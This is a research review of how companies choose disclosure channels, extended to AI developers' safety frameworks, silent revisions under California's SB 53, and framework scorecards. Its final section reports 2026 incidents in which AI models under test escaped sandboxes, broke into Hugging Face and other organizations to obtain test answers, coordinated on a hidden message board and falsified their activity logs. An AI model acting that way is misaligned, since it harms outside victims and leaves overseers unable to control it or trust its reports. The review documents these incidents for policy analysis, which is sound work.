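The lack of notice matters more if companies use Twitter to release new information as well as to advertise and repeat old news. Marshall and colleagues tested this on 4.4 million company posts made during trading hours between 2007 and 2022, excluding replies and reposts. They found that 65% of the posts came on days when the company had no earnings announcement, no annual, quarterly or Form 8-K filing, and at most one media article about it. Only 1.6% came on the day of an earnings announcement.

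A post on a quiet day may still repeat an announcement from the day before. Of the 1.3 million posts that software could sort by topic, 29% were advertising and customer engagement, and 7% were financial news.

The researchers therefore measured how far share prices moved, in either direction, from one minute before each post to one minute after it. They compared this with the same company's price movements at the same time on the same weekday over the previous quarter. On average, prices moved 0.126 percentage points more than the median for those earlier periods.

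Part of that gap would appear even if posts had no effect, because a few large movements can raise an average without changing the median. A second measure avoids this by comparing each movement with the average of the earlier periods. By that measure, prices still moved 0.14 standard deviations more than usual around posts.

The median post came with slightly less share price movement than usual, so the average reflects a minority of posts. Longer posts and posts containing more numbers tended to come with bigger movements, while links and pictures made no detectable difference. Financial news was the only topic that clearly stood out. These findings are better explained by some posts containing new information than by them drawing attention to old announcements. But a company may also post because of a current event, such as a product launch, that could move the share price even without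 the post.

Formally naming Twitter as a channel seems to have changed little. Marshall and colleagues found no significant change afterward in how prices reacted, how long the posts were or how often they contained financial news. Because so few companies gave notice, the test could have missed a modest effect.

The evidence that Twitter replaced other channels is weaker. The average company in the sample issued 196 press releases in 2015 and 154 in 2022, but the number of companies posting at least 100 times a year during trading hours also fell, from 721 to 570.

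### Forecasts that companies gave only on conference calls

Companies also released new information on conference calls, although regulators had discouraged this. The SEC recommended that companies publish material news in a press release before discussing it on a call. Until May 2009, the New York Stock Exchange prohibited its listed companies from announcing such news first on a call.

Lansford, Lee and Tucker (2009), in *Disclosure of Management Guidance in Conference Calls*, compared the press releases and calls of 451 of the largest American companies, nearly all for the 2005 financial year. They looked only at numerical forecasts for the year ahead. They read only the opening presentation of each call, which managers deliver from a script, so managers had chosen to include anything new in it.

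The researchers scored each forecast for importance, from ten points or more for earnings down to three or four for minor items. Among companies that gave any forecasts, an average of 48% of the points came from forecasts that appeared only on the call. The proportion varied widely by subject.

| Forecast | Companies giving it | Only on the call | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 255 | 36 | 14% |
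| Revenue | 154 | 49 | 32% |
| Tax expense | 188 | 131 | 70% |
| Gross margin | 51 | 37 | 73% |

Companies put most of the headline figures in the press release and left many details for the call. They could easily have included everything in the release, since the typical call started only about two hours later.

Investors appear to have reacted to forecasts that were given on the call but missing from the press release. Lansford and colleagues studied 348 companies that held their calls during trading hours and found that prices and trading volumes moved more in the first half hour when the call contained more of these forecasts. They controlled for the length of the call, the size of the earnings surprise and other factors. Managers who volunteer many forecasts may also be more informative in other ways, so some of the reaction could be to the rest of the presentation.

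The stock exchange's prohibition had no detectable effect, as companies listed there were no less likely than others to save forecasts for the call. Companies in industries prone to lawsuits saved forecasts for the call less often, while those with heavily traded shares did so more often, perhaps because they could count on a large audience. Companies also relied more on the call when their earnings had surprised analysts or when analysts disagreed about the coming year. The researchers suggest that managers in these situations wanted to explain their forecasts and take questions immediately.

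Companies that put more guidance in the press release gave less new guidance on the call. Lansford and colleagues take this as a sign that the two are substitutes, but part of the pattern results from their scoring, because a forecast in the press release can't also count as new on the call.

More recent work supports the idea that managers use calls for difficult subjects. Skinner (2024), in *Subject Matter Complexity and Disclosure Channel Richness*, found that managers tend to communicate complex information through "rich" channels, which offer more cues, more varied language and a chance to interact. Earnings calls are richer than press releases. The pattern also held in a small sample that covered every channel a company could have used. Skinner found some evidence that markets respond less to quarterly disclosures when the channel does not suit the complexity of the news.

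Managers may choose calls to help investors understand, as Skinner concludes, but people who read only the press release miss the details given on the calls. A similar division could arise in AI safety, where test results are complicated and the state laws require written reports but don't require developers to answer questions about them. A developer that explains its results in briefings for a few experts may help those experts understand the results but leave everyone else with a less useful document.

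### Unrelated good news on the day of a bad filing

A press release can also compete with a required filing for attention. In a study of distracting press releases described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Caleb Rawson, Brady Twedt and Jessica Watkins compared companies' Form 8-K filings, excluding those about earnings, with their same-day press releases. In a third of cases, the press release was about a different event from the filing.

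When the filing contained bad news, the company was 7% more likely to issue a press release with positive, unrelated news. If that is a relative increase on a base of about one third, it amounts to two or three extra releases per hundred bad-news filings. Using good news to distract from a bad filing therefore seems uncommon, and most unrelated releases are probably routine, since large companies publish news constantly.

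Two other patterns make coincidence a less convincing explanation for the extra cases. Companies were more likely to do this when their managers were about to sell shares and so would gain if the price fell more slowly. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, the behavior was also more pronounced when the company was obliged to disclose the bad news. Managers who have to file bad news may not want people to notice it, whereas those who volunteer it presumably do. Rawson and his co-authors also concluded that fear of lawsuits did not explain the pattern.

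The distraction apparently worked for a while, since share prices absorbed the bad news more slowly when an unrelated release came out on the same day, and people downloaded the filing from EDGAR less often. Segal and Segal also studied companies that combined good and bad news, but found no sign in market reactions that investors had missed anything. The results may differ because the two teams measured different things, as a price can react slowly but still react fully.

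Rawson and his co-authors examined only filings that came with a press release on the same day. Their results don't cover companies that filed bad news without issuing any release, which may be a simpler way to avoid attention.

An AI developer could draw attention away from a worrying safety result by publishing it on the day it launches a popular product. California's law makes this timing almost routine, because it lets a developer publish its transparency report when it deploys the model. So the timing alone would not show that the developer meant to distract anyone.

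### Social issues in three kinds of report

A company can raise the same subject in several documents, and investors may respond differently to each. *Is the medium the message?* (Hoepner, Korca and colleagues, 2026) followed 755 American companies from 2011 to 2015. It used a database whose software had searched SEC filings, financial reports and separate sustainability reports for social issues. These issues concerned employees, the safety and handling of products, and relations with communities and other outside groups.

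They compared these mentions with each company's idiosyncratic risk, which is the day-to-day fluctuation in its share price that market-wide factors do not explain. A mention counted as the first if the company had not raised any social issue in that kind of document since 2010.

| Document | First mention | Repeated mentions |
|---|---|---|
| SEC filing | Higher risk | No significant association |
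| Sustainability report | No significant association | Lower risk |
| Financial report | No significant association | Lower risk |

The paper's highlights link repeated mentions in all three channels to lower risk. Its results do not support that for SEC filings, where repeated mentions of employee issues were associated with higher risk. The finding about first mentions in SEC filings is much more consistent. It held for each of the three groups of issues, and when the researchers matched companies with similar ones that had not raised the issue.

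Hoepner and colleagues think investors respond to a combination of three things. Securities law makes a company liable for what it puts in an SEC filing, so a statement there is more credible than one in a sustainability report. Companies are also supposed to include a social issue in a filing only if it could affect their finances. Finally, a first mention is new information, from which investors may learn that managers have started to regard an issue as a possible source of lawsuits or costs, but not how large those costs would be.

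Results for companies that used more than one channel partly support this. Risk was higher still when a company first raised an issue in an SEC filing and a sustainability report in the same year. In some cases, risk was lower when the company had already covered the issue in another kind of report, which would be expected if surprise mattered.

The issue a company discloses could itself also explain the higher risk. Suppose a company discovers that one of its products is dangerous. Customer complaints and impending legal claims may make its share price more volatile and may also oblige it to mention the problem in its next filing. Matching companies by size, profitability and similar traits does not rule this out, because the matched company may have no dangerous product. The mining study in the previous section is better evidence that SEC filings have an effect of their own, because the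 safety records in that study were already public.

First mentions in SEC filings were also fairly rare, at 6.5% of the 2,982 yearly observations. Some may not have been the company's first, since the database started in 2010 and a company could have raised the issue in 2008 or 2009.

If companies believe that the first mention of a problem in an SEC filing unsettles investors, they have a reason to delay that mention or to raise the problem somewhere less formal beforehand. Either would change when investors learn of the problem and how much they can rely on what they read.

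### How many people open a filing

Anyone can read a company's filings in EDGAR, but few people seem to do so directly. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, used the database's server logs to count requests made from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after the company filed it. They concluded that investors generally do not do fundamental research, meaning research into the business behind a share.

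Other forms attracted even less interest. *How much is too much, how little is too little?*, an article about the study, reports 137,013 human requests for Form 4, which company insiders file when they trade their company's shares, although EDGAR held more than four million of these forms.

To count human readers, researchers have to remove requests from computer programs. The University of Notre Dame's *EDGAR Server Log* sets out how Loughran and McDonald's data series does this:

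1. Remove requests from programs that identify themselves as web crawlers, along with requests for index pages and requests that failed or that the server redirected.
2. Count the remaining downloads from each internet address on each day.
3. Treat every address with 50 or more downloads in a day as a robot, and exclude its downloads.

The last step is necessary because the operators of most programs that collect filings have no reason to identify them as programs. But it counts a program that downloads 40 filings a day as a person, and it may count a busy office whose staff share one address as a robot.

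Other researchers distinguish machines from people differently. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) counts an address as a machine if it downloads filings from more than 50 companies in a day. An analyst who opens 60 old filings from one company would therefore count as human under this rule, but as a robot under the Notre Dame rule. Ryans's *Using the EDGAR log file data set* compared three methods and found that they agreed on 96% of users. For a sample of annual reports, however, they differed by up to 27%, so the figure of 28.4 is approximate.

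The logs also leave out many readers. Li and Sun point out in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns* that the logs do not record people who get the same information from a company's own website, Yahoo Finance or Bloomberg. A journalist who opens a filing once may also pass its contents on to thousands of people. Because the logs measure only direct use of the official channel, they understate its reach.

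The figure is also hard to update. The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015, since updated) offers logs for January 2003 to June 2017 and May 2020 to June 2025, but the logs for the period in between are no longer available. According to the SEC's list of variables, the newer logs give only the time of each request and the file requested. Without internet addresses, researchers cannot apply either rule for identifying robots.

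Share prices also provide evidence that investors overlook filings. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* describes a study of changes in the wording of companies' regular reports. An investor who bought shares in companies whose reports had changed little and bet against those whose reports had changed a lot would have earned an extra 0.34% to 0.58% a month over the following year. The extra returns continued for up to 18 months, which suggests that the changes contained information most investors were slow to notice.

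### Software as an audience

Programs that download filings can matter more than the human readers researchers try to isolate, because investment firms use these programs to decide what to buy and sell. Robot requests to EDGAR rose sharply from 2008, while human requests stayed flat. Cao and colleagues found that when a company's filings attracted more machine downloads, trading started sooner after a filing became public.

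They also found that companies adapt to this audience. In filings from 2003 to 2016, companies expecting more machine downloads produced reports that software could process more easily. That may help everyone, but the companies also changed their vocabulary. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many investors' programs began using it to judge the tone of reports. Companies with many machine readers then cut their use of those words relative to companies with few. They made no such change to words from an older list that researchers had long used to represent how human readers judge tone.

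The two groups had followed similar trends up to 2010, so the list probably caused the change. Cao and colleagues cannot observe whether a program read each file it downloaded, so machine downloads are only a proxy for machine readers. Still, the finding is a warning for anyone who plans to monitor AI developers by running software over their safety documents. Illinois will require developers to provide machine-readable summaries, and a developer that knows how a program scores its summary can improve the score by changing the wording without changing its safety practices.

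AI system cards and safety frameworks appear to have no public readership figures comparable to those for EDGAR. The SEC has logs because it hosts the filings, and it began publishing the logs after Loughran and McDonald made a freedom of information request in 2013. AI developers host their own documents, and the state laws do not require them to disclose how many people open those documents. Interest in new models is high, so a system card may well attract far more readers than a typical annual report. Download counts, even if a developer published them, would not show how many readers reached the pages on catastrophic risk.

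## Content analyses of AI developers' safety documents

Outsiders can compare an AI developer's safety documents with each other, with earlier versions and with legal requirements, though they can't count the documents' readers. Most of this work concerns safety frameworks, which predate the laws that now require them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023 and that twelve had done so by December 2025. When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the developers it covers had to decide whether to make their existing policy the legally binding one.

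### One framework or two

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. In the announcement, Anthropic said its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would set out what it considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

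OpenAI made the same choice five months later. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company designates that document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU's Code of Practice. In its announcement on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It did not say which document had met SB 53's requirement between January and May.

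xAI, the developer of Grok, relies on one document. xAI (2025) states that its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated 30 December 2025, complies with SB 53. Google DeepMind and Meta both revised their existing frameworks in April 2026. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with related documents. The collection includes separate compliance documents only from Anthropic and OpenAI.

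| Developer | Separate compliance document | Main safety framework | Access to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2 (July 2026) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Compliance document on a portal that no longer holds its first three versions; all nine versions of the policy available |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Public PDFs |
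| xAI | None | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (revised June 2026) | Public PDF; Zhu took some earlier versions from the Internet Archive |
| Google DeepMind | None | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Public PDF; website lists all four versions |
| Meta | None | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (April 2026) | Public PDF; Zhu took the earlier version from the Internet Archive |

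The choice of document matters because SB 53 prohibits a large developer from violating its own frontier AI framework. If the developer's label decides which document counts as the framework, California can penalize Anthropic for departing from its compliance framework but not from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A court might look at the content instead, since the voluntary policies also describe how developers manage catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements covers both documents, but a promise made sincerely and later dropped is probably not a false statement.

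Some of Anthropic's most consequential promises are in its voluntary policy. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic says that if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy also provides for Risk Reports. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it publishes these every three to six months, that outside parties review them, and that they include its decision on whether to continue development given the risks.

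The compliance framework, however, covers more kinds of risk than the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. Someone who reads only one of the documents will therefore miss part of what Anthropic says about catastrophic risk.

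OpenAI warns that its two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and a newer compliance document, may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal threshold for computing power, so it can apply to models that the compliance document leaves out. On outside testing, OpenAI writes in the compliance document that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and it would be hard to show that a company had broken that commitment.

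xAI uses similar language about disclosure itself. It lists benchmark results and its adherence to the framework among the things it "may publish", and says it may redact them and give unredacted versions to vetted testers or government agencies. It also says it makes its models' operations transparent by placing them on public platforms such as X, where people can comment on them. Public use can reveal how a model behaves, but not what xAI found in its own tests.

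### Missing and replaced versions

Anthropic's compliance framework is the hardest of these documents to check over time. When Anthropic first published the framework, the portal made it difficult to download the file or copy its text. Only version 2 was available by the time Zhu collected the documents. Its changelog describes the three revisions since December 2025, but readers cannot verify those descriptions without the earlier texts.

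The changelog also leaves out important details. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but did not specify in the entry whether the new threshold is higher or lower. In July it changed another threshold in the legally binding document to match a revision made 16 days earlier to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

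Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* web page lists all four versions of its framework with their dates, but the posts announcing them can change. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3.0. Google marked the post as updated on the day it released version 3.1, so a reader may need an archived copy to see the original.

The same version number can refer to different texts. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version label. Almost all the changes were trivial, such as a corrected spelling. But by late March 2025 Meta had narrowed the scope of its framework without a new version label, excluding models that matched but did not exceed the most capable ones.

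### How Zhu measures silent revision

Zhu treats a framework as a collection of commitments, which are statements of what a developer will do, intends to do or may do. A change to a commitment is material if it alters one of six things: its scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Rewording with the same force does not count as material.

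Zhu then compares each material change with the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change is "announced" if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account identifies the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is "silent".

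If a revision contains M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, then:

- strict silent revision rate = (S + P) ÷ M
- lenient silent revision rate = S ÷ M

Zhu traced 61 commitments through Anthropic's April 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes. Four weakened a commitment and one added a new one. Anthropic's changelog and version history together listed three of these changes. They mentioned the subject of a fourth, how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, but not whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. They omitted the fifth, which concerned the models Anthropic uses as a comparison when deciding whether an internal model needs a Risk Report.

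With M = 5, P = 1 and S = 1, the strict rate is (1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

Anthropic also published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion. The redline contains all five changes, so Zhu puts both rates at zero when counting it as part of the account. However, Anthropic never states the direction of the last two changes, so readers have to work it out from the old and new wording. If Zhu had required a stated direction for the redline too, the strict rate would still be 40%.

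### What changed without notice

The main study, by Zhu, covers 710 commitments and twelve revisions in seven developers' safety documents. Zhu found 392 material changes in eight of the revisions, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and unannounced changes, is therefore 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only unannounced changes, is 30%. The rates exclude xAI's four revisions because the company published no account of them.

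| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
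| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Longer accounts did not reliably reveal more. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words with version 3.0, including a long explanation of why it was giving up its commitment to pause on its own if it could not meet its safety standards, but it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to maintain a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Strict rates tended to be lower when a developer listed more separate items. However, eight revisions are too few to rule out chance, and the relation almost disappeared once Zhu controlled for the number of changes.

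Google DeepMind's announcement of version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework could mislead a reader. Google said it had sharpened its definitions, but the new version removed the only numerical benchmark from one danger threshold. That threshold had referred to AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" and now refers only to "historical rates".

Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. That count includes changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, and leaving those out lowers the share to 70%. If the 173 new commitments are counted as changes too, weakenings make up slightly under half of all material changes. Meta, for instance, weakened 11 commitments but added 57.

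One minor weakening appears to be a direct response to regulation. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, writing in its changelog that it had adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU's Code both call for a yearly review, so the change reduced a voluntary practice to the level the law requires.

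### Weakenings and strengthenings

On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were unannounced or only partially announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings and 62% of additions. The rate was higher for weakenings than for strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, though several of these had only two to four strengthenings.

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organizations. The first is that changelog writers record the changes they meant to make and overlook others, which would explain why accounts are incomplete but not why they omit more weakenings. The second is that organizations publicize what they add and don't mention what they loosen. Zhu thinks the second fits better, but does not infer that anyone intended to conceal anything.

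The second explanation has less support on the lenient measure, by which 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a difference well within chance. Developers mentioned the subject of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they were less likely to say clearly what had changed when it was a weakening.

Moving a commitment to another document is the closest thing in this study to a change of disclosure channel. Zhu found only eight cases in which a commitment survived only in a related document or in a section of non-binding recommendations, and the accounts did not fully report six of them. In one case, Anthropic removed detailed plans for security audits from its voluntary policy. Its compliance framework, which Anthropic treats as legally binding, contains a less detailed statement that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them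 independently reviewed. Zhu took this statement from the framework's July 2026 version. Earlier versions are no longer on the portal, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework already contained the statement when Anthropic revised the policy in February.

Zhu also split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53's duty to justify material changes took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones. This is very weak evidence about the law's effect. One of the later revisions was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic does not treat as its SB 53 framework, and another was by Naver, a South Korean company.

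xAI's revision of June 2026 is more relevant, because xAI had said that this document complied with SB 53. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of them weakenings, and found no published account of any kind. xAI had previously promised not to deploy a model that was dishonest at least half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The new version replaces that limit with a general statement about judging whether risks are acceptable. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, which leaves "material modification" undefined, but a change like this is a natural candidate for a published justification.

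### How far to trust the coding

Zhu was the only person who coded the commitments. A Claude model coded all 710 first. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. When the same model repeated the task three times, the runs agreed well with each other but classified many more changes as partially announced than Zhu had. Zhu re-examined the 249 disputed cases, had new instances of the model code them without seeing the earlier answers, and revised the results again.

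These corrections barely affected the strict rate, which had been 67%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because many changes Zhu had first classified as silent turned out to be partially mentioned.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The models' agreement with Zhu's codes on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Both the strict rate and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depend on that distinction.

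All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies whose documents they judged. Anthropic's rates are not unusually low, but it would be worth repeating the test with another company's model and with human coders.

The results also depend on how finely one divides a document. If a changelog describes a whole section in one vague line, splitting that section into three commitments produces three unannounced changes instead of one. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate was 49% and the lenient rate 20%. No similar study covers other kinds of corporate policy, so it is unclear whether AI developers are worse than other companies at describing their revisions.

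The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the individual examples, which anyone can check because Zhu published the old text, the new text and any relevant passage from the developer's account. The examples alone show that readers who rely on changelogs will miss some important changes.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to a framework, but not to identify every change. The EU's Code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, but a developer can satisfy that with a general description.

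Such a list would help auditors, because an auditor who compares a developer's conduct only with its current framework accepts every earlier weakening as the new baseline. Complying should take little work, since a developer already knows what it changed and Zhu would accept a redline. The EU's AI Office could also calculate the silent revision rate itself, because signatories to the Code must send it each updated framework within five business days.

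Redlines have drawbacks, though. Six of the 15 marked passages in the one Zhu examined were purely editorial. A redline of a complete rewrite might be almost unreadable, and Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. A list of changes written by the developer would be easier to read, but then the developer would decide which changes were material.

A duty to list changes could also encourage developers to make fewer specific commitments, because a vague framework needs fewer corrections as practices change. Requiring developers to keep every earlier version online would avoid that problem and provide much of the same benefit, since anyone can compare two texts with software. The developer's own statement of direction would still be useful, because regulators could hold the company to it.

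### Scores for frameworks and developers

Several groups have scored frameworks against their own lists of what a good one should contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

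A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which the researchers take as evidence that developers could do much better without new science. The gap between the combined score and the median was largest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), at 75% versus 20%. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

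All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently better suited to helping companies develop their own risk management than to letting outsiders hold the companies to account.

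A framework can score low and still comply with SB 53, whose requirements are much easier to meet than the 65 criteria adapted from the nuclear and aviation industries. The researchers checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and a company may not do what it has written, so a developer with a high score may still be unsafe.

SB 53 could encourage vague language, since a developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework and a promise to "consider" something is hard to break. However, the frameworks were already vague before the law took effect. Of the two developers described above that dropped thresholds, Google DeepMind did so a week before Newsom signed SB 53, and xAI did so six months after the law took effect.

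The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, later reported in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published more detailed frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It still found some of the same faults and thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly welcomed a stronger security standard but found the new governance section thin.

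The timing suggests that the laws led developers to write more, but by 2026 developers also had more dangerous capabilities to write about. The index has no comparison group, so it cannot be used to separate these causes.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of information, including training data and how people use the models. Its 2024 edition supplied some of the evidence behind California's policy report. According to Zhu, the editions through 2025 show that developers became more transparent at first and then less so. The 2025 edition came out that December, just before SB 53 took effect, so it could serve as a baseline for later editions.

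These scores measure whether developers have addressed the topics on a researcher's list, while Zhu's rate measures whether they have told readers about revisions. Neither method can detect a worrying test result that a developer knows about but has not published.

### Statements about training data

California's AB 2013, which took effect at the same time as SB 53, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to build their generative AI systems. It is a useful comparison because several companies had to answer the same list of questions. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the first statements from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

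OpenAI posted a short document on its help site, describing its sources as publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and computer-generated synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law, including how it obtained and processed data.

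All three statements were public, but one was on a help site, one on a corporate transparency site and one on a compliance portal. Someone looking for all of them would have to know where each company had put its own. xAI instead sued to block the law.

Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the statements was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to prompt changes in how companies train their models. They traced part of the problem to the law. Early drafts required "a description" of the datasets, but after companies objected on grounds such as trade secrets, the legislature required only "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges instead of exact numbers.

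Outsiders also have few ways to check even these summaries. A model may learn from a book without reproducing its text, so outsiders cannot reliably tell from testing the model whether a developer left a source out. Shen and colleagues note that complaints may have to come from people who already know the facts, such as data workers and suppliers.

The difference between Anthropic's statement and the other two shows that a company can disclose more than its competitors under the same law. But these were the companies' first statements, and the comparison leaves out what each had previously published about its data. It therefore cannot show whether a company with a short official summary had also begun to disclose less elsewhere.

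### The missing before-and-after study

No published study appears to compare the channels that AI developers used for safety information before and after SB 53 took effect. Zhu's comparison of the periods before and after January 2026 comes closest, but it measures how fully developers described revisions to their frameworks, not where they published safety information. Zhu also excluded system cards, where developers report most of their test results, and did not examine social media or private briefings.

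Counting documents would not fill the gap. OpenAI had one safety framework when the law took effect and two by June 2026, but it says the two overlap in some areas.

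## Case reports from 2026: AI incidents the reporting laws did not clearly cover

The most direct evidence of how AI developers disclose safety problems comes from individual incidents, since there is no before-and-after study of these companies. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A California official later said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Nearly everything the public knows about the breach came from companies, outside researchers and reporters who apparently had no duty to publish it.

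### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to publish an account of the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system that reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, still does not identify the attacker.

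On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped a closed test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to obtain the answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that on 20 July OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident, in which another unreleased model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

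A week later, on 28 July, OpenAI updated its post to say that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also said the models had used four accounts on other services during the breach, and "a few accounts" in other tests. On 29 July it announced an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. OpenAI dated each update, but anyone who read only the first version did not learn of the other victims.

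Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open. Meta disclosed a similar incident soon afterward.

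How much people learned about these incidents depended on the channel. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a rough transcript of a hearing on 10 August, records Kyla Guru of Anthropic telling California legislators that no customer data was affected. In its written account, Anthropic says that Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of one organization's production data. Both statements could be true if Guru meant Anthropic's own customers, but someone who heard only the testimony would have thought the incident was less serious.

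The outside review of OpenAI's breach appeared in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents (running copies of the models) had found a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs. The review covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

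In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had said in a post on 28 July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. That may still be true, but the post did not mention the German incident.

### Why nobody can count the undisclosed incidents

The breach shows that a developer's models can harm another company during an internal test, and that a state with an incident-reporting law may conclude that no report is due. One case is not enough to tell how often this happens or how often developers disclose it.

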